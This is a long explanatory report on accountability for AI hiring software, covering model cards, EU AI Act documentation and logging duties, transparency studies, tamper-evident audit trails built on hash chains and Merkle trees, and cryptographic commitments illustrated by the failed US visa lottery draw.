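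As a downstream provider, the hiring vendor would receive a description of how the developer cleaned and filtered the training data, but only the authorities would see the form's field on measures to detect bias in those data. The form also has no field for test results or known limitations, which are the main reasons for reading a model card. The vendor could ask for more. According to Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, signatories must normally supply within 14 days whatever a downstream provider needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. They must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, but the code only encourages them to publish any of it. These commitments do not cover models under a free and open-source licence that meet certain conditions, unless the models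 pose systemic risk, so the developer of the vendor's open-weight model may be exempt.

### What a model card leaves out

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents of the technical file in nine numbered items. The table compares them with the seven usual sections of a model card.

| Model card section | Annex IV item | What Annex IV adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 | Provider's name, relation to earlier versions, instructions for the deployer |
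| How to start | 1 | Hardware, software versions and interaction with other systems |
| Training | 2(a)–(d) | Reasons for design choices, trade-offs, use of other companies' models; origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of data |
| Evaluation | 2(g), 3, 4 | Accuracy for particular groups, possible discriminatory effects, why the measures suit the system, dated and signed test reports |
| Limitations | 3 | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
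| Environmental impact | 2(c), in part | Computing resources used, but nothing on emissions |
| Citation | None | Nothing |
| None | 2(e) | Measures for human oversight |
| None | 2(f), 6 | Planned changes, and changes made during the system's life |
| None | 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures |
| None | 5 | How the provider manages risk |
| None | 7, 8 | Standards applied and the EU declaration of conformity |
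| None | 9 | Plan for monitoring the system after sale |

Most items that have no counterpart in a model card concern what the provider does around the model and after the sale. A model card could not easily cover them, because its author often doesn't know what product somebody will build with the model. BigScience, for instance, could warn against using its model to score job applicants, but could not describe how a recruiter would supervise the scores.

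The evaluation row matters most to the applicant. Liang and colleagues found that model cards tend to give one overall score for the whole test set, which can conceal errors in a small group. Suppose the vendor tests its software on 1,000 past applicants, 50 of whom had career breaks. If the software misjudges 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the other 950, its overall accuracy is 95%, even though it misjudges 80% of the people with career breaks. Annex IV requires the provider to report accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends the system to be used, but someone still has to think of testing for career breaks.

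The item on datasets mentions datasheets, so a provider can reuse a document that engineers already know. But the provider can't simply hand over datasheets and model cards received from others, because the file must also explain how the provider used, integrated or modified the components they describe.

### Which European standards exist

Annex IV lists the subjects to document but doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what a good test report looks like. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply that detail. If a system conforms to a standard whose reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

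In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

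EN 18286 covers how a provider governs its work, controls a system throughout its life and maintains documentation, and it mainly supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates the effect of a document about company procedures. A vendor could follow it and have an orderly process for approving test reports while still choosing uninformative tests. The standards on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still in development in October 2026.

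Because of this delay, the first providers to prepare technical files will have to write more. Annex IV lets a provider list the harmonised standards it has applied, but a provider that has not applied them must describe in detail how it met each requirement. Authorities will also have no common basis for comparing the files. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It recommends the code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

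### How complete are the documents?

The largest study of model cards used data from October 2022, before the present generation of chatbots. Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face and found cards in 32,111 of them (42.8%), which accounted for 90.5% of downloads. However, a file did not need to contain much to count as a card, because Hugging Face displays each model's README, the introductory file that accompanies most software, under the label "Model Card" (*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, 2022).

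The researchers used keywords to identify which sections each card contained. Training was the most common, appearing in 74.3% of cards, while 17.4% had a section on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Sections on limitations and evaluation were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, appearing in 39% and 47% of their cards. Model-building tools had automatically generated most of the environmental sections, which suggests that developers will disclose more when it takes them no effort.

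Evaluation results are probably more common now. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics and architecture descriptions in over 90% of them, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how to understand the model's outputs. The sample is too small and too different from the earlier one to measure a trend.

Information missing from a model card may be published elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined 26 models that write program code and scored their disclosure on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, with a maximum of five points for each. Model cards averaged 1.77 points and technical papers 2.47. All 26 model cards left out Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, although some of the technical papers gave the figures. A researcher can combine information from several documents, but an employer choosing hiring software is unlikely to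 try.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest companies' disclosure on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 41 for 13 companies, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a good test score comes from the model having seen the questions during training.

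The fall from 58 to 41 may overstate the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers also revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies cannot explain why Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, though the new indicators might. The facts that companies have stopped publishing are clearer evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the most transparent companies in the index, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but omitted them in 2025.

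Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined how AI evaluations cover seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. They collected 186 reports that developers had issued with new models, including model cards and system cards, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each treatment of a subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

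This comparison puts developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that ignored a subject received a zero, while outsiders who tested nothing were left out of the sample. The researchers also scored how much each source reported, not whether the tests were sound. The change over time is more informative because it compares developers only with each other. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 1.25 across the seven subjects. The 22 released in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.28, although the next quarter's releases averaged 0.66.

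Ten interviews with people at organisations that develop models help explain the decline. One interviewee called the environment a "touchy subject" that companies avoid so as not to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The sample is small, but the explanation fits the figures, since developers reported environmental impacts more fully in earlier years and so evidently knew how.

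System cards are particularly weak in describing outside testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about the methods. Sometimes the evaluator or the company publishes the details elsewhere.

A good model card also doesn't show how a product built on the model behaves. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 widely used AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. For 135 of 240 safety-related entries, the researchers found nothing public about the agent itself, and only four agents had safety evaluations specific to them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30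 replied with substantive comments. Some firms may have run tests without publishing them. The hiring vendor could likewise test its ranking software thoroughly, or it could test nothing and cite the underlying model's card.

Counting completed sections can mislead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete report as proof of a rigorous evaluation. All the studies above measure disclosure, so a company could improve its figures by describing poor tests in full. Those descriptions would still help a forum, which could then criticise the tests.

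### Does documentation change what people do?

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed model cards affects downloads. They chose 42 fairly popular models with no card or a very short one, and one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for them. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The researchers compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the cards were added, then subtracted the change in a control group of 92 similar models whose documentation they had not altered.

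The new cards went online in two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday reduced activity after the first batch. That is possible, but the larger batch showed no visible effect, and the experiment as a whole is weak evidence that cards attract users.

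Downloads also don't measure what readers noticed. A detailed card may make a model look professional to someone who never reaches the section on limitations. A developer who reads that section carefully might decide against the model, which would count as a failure in the experiment. The trial by Cowgill and colleagues is more relevant to engineers' work, although it tested technical guidance instead of a datasheet. Most engineers who received the guidance did not follow it. Engineers may well fail to act on datasheets too, and a warning that groups are missing from the data is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know how to correct for their absence.

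### Can a forum trust documents written by the party it is judging?

Developers or providers describe their own work in all five kinds of document, and they have reasons to describe it favourably or defensively. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models they studied, compared with 11.6% of limitations sections across all cards. One such disclaimer is a statement that the model was not intended for production use. These disclaimers may be honest warnings, but developers can also cite them in their defence if something goes wrong.

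Outsiders can't write these documents themselves because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, only developers can report with authority on the origin of their data, their infrastructure and costs, and the people who moderate content for them. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias, but they can't see how many people labelled its data or what the company paid them. The practical alternative is to let developers write the documents, despite their conflict of interest, and penalise them for lying.

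The AI Act provides for fines on anyone who gives a national authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, according to *Chapter XII*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act's rules on penalties. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A hiring vendor with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €200,000.

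Breaching a provider's main duties carries a higher maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, or €600,000 for the same vendor. A vendor whose software seriously breaches the Act might therefore risk giving a false answer, because a truthful one could lead to a larger fine. The rules partly correct for this by making co-operation with the authorities a factor in setting the fine.

California's SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, both for such statements and for failing to publish a required document. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The full duties apply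 to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general approach. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices because they have much of the technical expertise, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The threat of a penalty gives a written statement more weight than a press release, but it works best when the claims are specific. "We take fairness seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, unlike "we tested the software on 50 applicants with career breaks". Annex IV helps by requiring test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

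A developer can also change a commitment without drawing attention to the change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the safety frameworks in which frontier developers promise to test for dangerous capabilities and explain how they will respond. He then checked whether each developer's own account of a revision identified the important changes. By a strict standard, developers failed to identify 64% of them, or 30% if a vague mention of the subject was enough. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left these unidentified more often than changes that strengthened one (70% compared with 52%). An AI system did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Anthropic has published marked-up versions of several revisions,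 showing every alteration. California requires developers to justify a material change to a framework within thirty days, but not to list what they changed.

Penalties and marked-up revisions help only if somebody reads the documents. The AI Office gets information from the model documentation form only if it requests it, and a national authority may never open a particular vendor's technical file. In the hiring case, the authority might have no reason to ask for the file until the applicant complained, and by then the software could have ranked thousands of other people.

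## What must a log record so that an outsider can reconstruct a decision?

Suppose the applicant complains and the equality regulator opens an investigation. The vendor's technical file describes the software's design and tests, but the investigator needs to know what happened to one application. She has to find out which version of the software scored it, what text the software received, what score the software gave, where the employer had set the cut-off, and whether a recruiter opened the application before the rejection went out.

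Software can log some of these facts as it runs. But the log will not usually contain the employer's reasons for choosing the cut-off, or the name of the manager who let the software send rejections without a recruiter. An audit trail combines the log with records of such human decisions, in the order people made them.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find that the mortgage doesn't suit her income. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was live that day, what instructions and settings engineers had given it, and who had approved them. According to the paper, many organisations scatter these facts across places such as configuration files and email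 threads, which makes it hard to assemble a timeline. The paper does not measure how common the problem is.

### Recording human choices as well as outputs

English judges who review a public body's decision ask whether officials reached it properly, and rarely whether it was the right one. For example, officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. They have no general duty to give reasons. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) apply this method to automated decisions in any sector, though they don't propose that private companies should meet the standards of public law. They argue that an outsider can judge much of a decision without understanding the model's inner workings, as long as the organisations involved have recorded how they ran the process.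 They call such a process reviewable.

Their framework has four stages, which they divide into twelve steps. The right-hand column applies it to the hiring case.

| Stage | Steps | What the vendor or employer would record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why the employer wanted a ranking; any assessment of discrimination; the contract, including rights to inspect the vendor's work |
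| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Whose past hiring decisions the vendor used; which features it chose and which it rejected; test results |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Recruiters' training; inputs, scores and human actions; the rejection email; later checks for bias |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system and what they found; repairs; which records went to whom |

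The early stages matter because a fault may lie outside the model. If the employer raised the cut-off to save recruiters' time, a perfect record of the model's calculations would not explain why the applicant was rejected. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can even mislead people about where the problem lies.

Developers also make judgements that look technical. A university might use school grades as a measure of future success, and a hiring vendor might treat unbroken employment as a sign of reliability. They even have to choose a definition of fairness. Critics of a US model that predicted reoffending found that, among defendants who committed no further crimes, it had rated black defendants as medium or high risk at more than double the rate for white defendants. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at broadly the same rate.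 Cobbe and colleagues point out that, in practice, a model cannot satisfy both definitions. A reviewer therefore needs to know which one the developers chose and why.

Records of use have to describe what people actually did. The employer's manual may require recruiters to read every borderline application, but busy recruiters may have stopped doing so months ago.

Cobbe and colleagues ask organisations to work out in advance who might call them to account, and to keep records that are accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to those people or bodies. Recording everything would be simpler, but reviewers would then have to search a huge amount of mostly irrelevant material. Researchers, officials and company representatives who met in Virginia in November 2024 also concluded that "just log everything" would fail, according to *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems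 Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

The workshop also distinguished rules that require an action from rules that forbid one. If a recruiter had to read each application, one log entry per application could show that somebody opened it. To show that the software does not discriminate against women, an investigator needs the results for many applicants, with enough information to compare groups. Albiston and colleagues think that a record of well-chosen actions can often support a claim that a system obeyed a prohibition, even if it does not strictly prove it. But engineers have to choose which actions to record when they design the system, since they can't add records of past applicants once a complaint arrives.

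### What one entry might contain

The following invented entry covers the moment when the employer's system rejected the applicant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | No. 731: rejection sent |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:15:07 UTC |
| Model version | Ranking model 4.2.1, configuration 17 |
| Input reference | Application A-388, with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the submitted file |
| Output | Score of 41 out of 100 |
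| Threshold | 60 |
| Human action | None: no recruiter opened the application |
| Approver | Head of recruitment, staff no. R-07, who authorised automatic rejection below the threshold (event no. 112) |
| Previous hash | 9c1e… |
| Hash of this entry | 52ab… |

This entry shows the investigator that no recruiter intervened and that a named manager had authorised the arrangement. She can look up event 112 for the reasons the manager gave. The entry does not show whether the career break lowered the score. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail can establish the order of events but not whether one caused another.

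To get better evidence of the cause, the investigator could ask the vendor to load version 4.2.1 with the same configuration, score the application again, and then score a copy in which the two missing years contain an ordinary job. If the score rises from 41 to 66, she has good evidence that the applicant lost her place because of the gap. This test works only if the vendor has kept the old version. If the software uses a language model whose output varies between runs, the investigator would also need to repeat the test several times and compare the average scores.

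The field for human action is the hardest to fill in usefully. A system can easily record that a recruiter opened a file and clicked "reject", but not whether the recruiter read every line or only glanced at the score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs, which cover matters such as inputs, outputs, software versions and errors, therefore miss many serious failures, including failures in how people divided the work and supervisors who never really supervised. The paper concludes that such logs are not enough to comply with the AI Act when people and software work together on high-risk decisions. Courts may read the Act differently, but the practical point is sound. An employer could ask recruiters to write a short reason whenever they follow or overrule a score. Some would soon paste in the same sentence each time, but that repetition might itself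 suggest to an investigator that they weren't reviewing applications carefully.

### How an audit trail works

Ojewale and colleagues' design for language models has three layers, called capture, store and use. Most of it would also suit any ranking software.

In the capture layer, developers attach small pieces of code to the tools they already use. Each piece sends a structured message about events such as the start of a training run, a test result, a new release or a change of settings. Every message includes fixed identifiers for the model, dataset and installation, so that an investigator can connect a score in September with a training run in March.

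People add their own decisions to the same stream. The design provides for three types: an approval, a waiver that lets someone depart from a normal safeguard, and an attestation, in which someone vouches for a fact such as the licence on a dataset. Each entry must include its author, the systems it covers, a reason or statement, and references to supporting documents. If the vendor's product manager released version 4.2.1 before anyone had finished testing it on applicants with career breaks, she would have to enter a waiver. Without it, investigators might have to learn about the unfinished testing from an old email or from her memory.

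The store layer keeps these messages in a file. Programs can add entries to it but should never change old ones. If several companies are involved, each can keep its own file and give the others a signed reference to particular entries, along with a few harmless details such as a version number. The regulator could then check that the model inside the vendor's software is the one its developer released, without seeing either company's confidential records. This works only if all the companies take part, and the developer of a free open-weight model may have little reason to do so. It also requires matching identifiers, especially when one decision passes through several models or AI agents.

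In the use layer, an investigator filters the entries to build a timeline for one installation, compare two versions, or check whether a change was made before or after it was approved. The system can also log any export of entries as evidence. Regulators or industry bodies could add rules for particular sectors. One of the researchers' examples is a rule that the log must show an approval before any high-risk system goes live, so that a missing approval becomes visible. For hiring software, a similar rule could require a recruiter to make an entry before every rejection.

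The researchers also wrote a small open-source program to demonstrate the design. It records training runs automatically, gives managers a form for entering approvals, and checks whether anybody has altered the file. They found that using it required few changes to existing code. They did not test whether an investigator could use the file to solve a real case, and they leave to future research the question of whether audit trails change anyone's behaviour. They warn that a busy system may generate millions of entries, so investigators will need software to search and summarise them.

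### How hashes reveal an altered entry

The vendor and the employer keep the files that an investigator would use against them. After a complaint, someone at the employer might change "no recruiter opened the application" to "read by recruiter". Cryptography can make such a change detectable.

A cryptographic hash function calculates a short value of fixed length, called a hash, from data of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that a file has not changed.

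A hash chain uses this property to tie each entry to everything before it. If eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The system calculates the hash for entry 731 by joining the hash from entry 730 to the text of entry 731 and running the result through the hash function. The hash for entry 732 then depends on the hash for 731, and so on. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program by Ojewale and colleagues uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

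If someone alters entry 731, its text no longer produces the stored hash. They can replace that hash, but entry 732 then fails the check because the system calculated its hash from the old value. Repairing 732 causes a mismatch at 733, so to hide the change they have to recalculate every hash from 731 to the end of the file. An auditor can find an incomplete repair by checking the chain from the start until a hash doesn't match.

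Checking the whole chain is slow if the file is large, and it may expose other applicants' details to the checker. A Merkle tree lets someone check one entry alone. Suppose the vendor's log has 1,048,576 entries from all its customers. The system hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 values. It repeats the pairing and hashing, halving the number of values each round, until one value remains after 20 rounds. This value, called the root, depends on every entry in the log.

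To prove that the applicant's entry is in the log, the vendor gives the investigator the entry and 20 hashes. The investigator hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 20 and hashes again to get the value one level up. She repeats this with each remaining hash until she reaches the top. If her result equals the root that the vendor published earlier, the entry was in the log when the vendor published that root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes and do not show the contents of anyone else's entry. If the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash.

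These methods are decades old, take little computation and produce small proofs, so their overhead is a poor reason to keep hiring records in a file that anyone can edit. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces Merkle trees to 1988 and their use in time-stamping to the early 1990s, and describes a version for small connected devices that processes more than 130,000 entries a second. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes. It also describes the best-known application, Certificate Transparency, in which public logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Those systems can prove that a certificate is in a log and that a newer version of the log still contains the older one unchanged.

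### What the hashes cannot detect

An operator who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate every later hash to produce a new, valid hash chain. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining ones already form a valid chain. An auditor can detect either kind of tampering only by comparing the chain with a hash that the operator cannot change. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but for a plain chain this is true only if the auditor already has the latest hash from another source. They list outside time-stamping as an option, but their demonstration program stores the hashes in the same file as the entries.

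*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that also keeps the chain's length and latest hash in a separate file. The system can then detect a shortened log, as long as the separate file is intact. But both files are on the same machine, so someone with full control of it could change both. The paper acknowledges that the separate file does not amount to outside proof.

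A better arrangement is to send the latest hash or root regularly to an outsider. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a system for controlling and recording the actions of AI agents, which calculates a Merkle root for each batch of entries and has it time-stamped. The plan is eventually to use providers that meet the EU's rules on electronic trust services, which would give the time-stamped roots a legal presumption of integrity. An operator could still rewrite entries made since the last time-stamp. If the employer sent a root every midnight, someone could alter the 09:15 rejection undetected only before that midnight, when hardly anyone would know that the applicant was going to complain.

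Time-stamps also cannot reveal events that the system never logged. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, but the hashes can only show that nobody has removed an entry since the system wrote it. If the employer switched logging off for an afternoon, or a manager rejected applicants from a private spreadsheet, the hash chain would still be valid. The hashes cannot detect false entries either, such as a recruiter marking an application as read without reading it.

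Investigators have to look for such gaps by comparing records that different people control. If the employer's mail server sent 412 rejections and the vendor's log contains only 405 scores, someone has to explain the other seven. The employer's system could also send each applicant a receipt containing the hash of her application, and she could later demand proof that the log included it. Showing that the system applied the right rule to her application may require a different kind of cryptographic proof.

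### What the AI Act requires, and for how long

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

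The Act has no such list for hiring software, so the vendor has to decide which events are relevant. It could log every score and software error but not whether a recruiter opened the application, and still argue that it had provided an appropriate level of traceability. A regulator might disagree, but could not cite a field that the Act requires and the log lacks.

National guidance is more specific. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), lists 19 kinds of information that logs commonly contain. One of its examples, a system for promoting employees, is close to the hiring case. The agency suggests recording who performed each action, the candidates' profiles and scores, the assessors' notes, and the final decision with its justification. It also suggests an alert when the system detects a discriminatory pattern. For the same example, it recommends that a professional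 who neither developed nor administers the system be in charge of capturing the records. This would make it harder for people under investigation to leave out events that reflect badly on them.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

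Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If the vendor runs the ranking software on its own servers, it probably holds the scores while the employer holds the record of what recruiters did. The investigator would then have to get both records and match them. If the records use different identifiers or one company's clock is wrong, she may not be able to tell whether a recruiter opened the application before or after the rejection.

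Six months may also be too short. An applicant may take that long to learn that others with career breaks had the same experience, and a claim for damages may start even later. Because the Act refers to the system's purpose, regulators can argue for a longer period in hiring. But an employer that deletes its logs as soon as the six months end can say that it kept them for the only specific period the text gives.

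Technical standards may settle some of these details. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, covers what logging systems should be able to do and offers a common model for the information, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page. By June 2026 it had reached the final-draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had just gone out for formal comment (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the standards supporting the Act, but iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If that date holds, vendors will have about six months to adapt their software before the logging duties begin to apply to hiring in December 2027. Following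 the standards will not meet all of a vendor's duties, since logging can support human oversight but cannot satisfy the Act's separate requirements on competent and properly authorised supervisors, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes.

### Keeping evidence while protecting privacy

The records that would help the applicant most are also highly personal. Her application shows that she spent two years caring for a child, and a recruiter's notes may contain frank opinions about her. Cobbe and colleagues warn that leaks of detailed records can harm people, particularly those who are already vulnerable, and that police or surveillance agencies may be interested in the records. They recommend encryption, strict limits on access and a log of everyone who has viewed the records.

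Recruiters have an interest in privacy too. An employer could measure how many seconds each recruiter spends on an application, which would help distinguish real oversight from automatic clicking. It could also use these figures to discipline slow workers. Ojewale and colleagues say that audit trails should not become an excuse for monitoring staff, but an investigator who wants to know whether anybody read the application has few other sources.

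Hash chains make the conflict sharper because if the log contains the text of the application and the employer later has to erase it under data protection law, the chain fails the check from that entry onwards. Engineers avoid this by storing the application elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log. The employer can then delete the application without breaking the chain. An outsider could guess short or predictable data, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possibility, so the system should add a secret random number to such data before hashing it. *Mandato* uses hashes in a similar way for sensitive values, so that the operator can disclose them later without keeping personal data in bulk.

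Deleting the application still destroys evidence, because the investigator can't then score it again with the career break removed. But the applicant probably has a copy of what she sent. If its hash matches the one in the log, the investigator knows it is the file the employer received and can repeat the test. If the system added a secret number before hashing, the employer must also have kept that number or given it to her.

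Her copy cannot show whether the software penalised women in general, because that requires other applicants' records. AESIA advises organisations to keep such records for as long as they need them to ensure a non-discriminatory process, and not to destroy anything involved in legal proceedings. But most deletions will happen before anyone complains. After erasing the applications, the employer could keep statistics such as the average scores of applicants with and without career breaks. These would take up little space and reveal little about any one person, but the employer would have to think of comparing career breaks before deleting the files.

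## Can an operator prove that it followed a rule without revealing how its system works?

A hash chain can show the investigator that nobody has changed the recorded score of 41 since the rejection, but not that the vendor's software gives this application 41 or that the vendor scored everyone else the same way. The vendor could settle both questions by handing over its software, but it may want to protect its trade secrets, and applicants who learned the scoring rule might tailor their applications to it.

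*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an operator could keep its software secret and still prove that it had applied the same rule to everyone. The writers included computer scientists and lawyers, and they took their goal, procedural regularity, from the American constitutional principle of due process. A process is procedurally regular if each person can know that the operator applied the same procedure to her as to everyone else and did not design it to disadvantage her in particular.

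Procedural regularity requires an operator to use one rule for every decision, and to fix and record that rule before it knows whom it will judge. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. If the decision involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the random numbers. An employer violates procedural regularity if it invents a penalty for career breaks after reading an applicant's file, but not if it has always penalised every career break.

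### The visa lottery that failed to randomise

The main example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers people from countries that send few immigrants a chance of permanent residence. The State Department grants up to 50,000 of these visas a year. Its regulations require a computer to number the petitions as they arrive and then put those from each region in random order, so that officials can select from the top of each list. The Department received almost 15 million petitions for the 2012 programme, according to *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit's appeal judgment in a lawsuit over the draw.

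The Department posted the results on 1 May 2011. People soon complained that nearly all the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October 2010, the first two days of a thirty-day application period. By the time officials closed the website on 5 May, about 22,000 winners had seen their results. The Department then voided the draw because the new program, which was meant to shuffle the petitions, had selected them almost in order of arrival, and 98% of the winning petitions came from those two days. Some winners sued to keep their places, but the courts refused because the regulations required a random order. Most of the plaintiffs were not selected in the second draw.

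The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) attributes the failure mainly to inadequate testing. Managers had replaced a commercial statistics program that had worked for years with one that a single contractor wrote, tested and installed. The tests checked each region's limit and the total number of winners, but not whether the order was random. The firm that ran the old program learned of the change only when it was time for the draw.

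Even a draw that works can attract suspicion. Kroll and colleagues write that some entrants suspect the US government of choosing favourites, and that winners may face reprisals from people who think they collaborated with American agencies. Publishing the program would not prove that the draw was fair. The program appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could run it again and get the same winners. A corrupt official could also run the draw thousands of times in private and announce a result in which a friend won, which would still be consistent with the published code. Publishing the applications would help outsiders check the draw, but many entrants don't want anyone to know that they applied.

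### How to run a draw that the operator cannot rig

The proposed redesign relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The operator uses a secret file to compute a short value, which it publishes, and a key, which it keeps. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the published value. When the operator later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the value, and the operator cannot substitute a different file. A simple way to make a commitment is to attach a long random number to the file and hash the two together.

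With these tools, the State Department could run the lottery as follows:

1. Long before the draw, it publishes a commitment to its program in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
2. Before anyone applies, it chooses a secret random number and publishes a commitment to that number.
3. When applications close, it publishes commitments to all of them, in a fixed order.
4. Outsiders supply another random number, for example by drawing numbered balls at a public ceremony. The Department combines it with its own secret number to make a seed, a short value from which the program calculates every random choice it needs. The same seed always produces the same draw.
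5. The Department announces the results and gives each entrant a zero-knowledge proof that her result follows from the committed program, the committed applications and the seed.

The Department cannot pick its secret number to suit the balls, because it committed to the number first. The people at the ceremony cannot influence the result, because they don't know the secret number. The Department also cannot move a friend's application to a winning position after it learns the seed. In one real case of insider fraud, an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association in the United States went to prison for rigging a lottery. He installed software on the computer that made the draws and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

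With commitments alone, the Department could still cheat by committing to a meaningless file, or by claiming to have lost the key when a court asked for it. The court could then assume that the missing file would have hurt the Department's case, as American courts may do when someone destroys evidence, but this might happen years after the draw. A zero-knowledge proof issued with the results would reveal the problem immediately.

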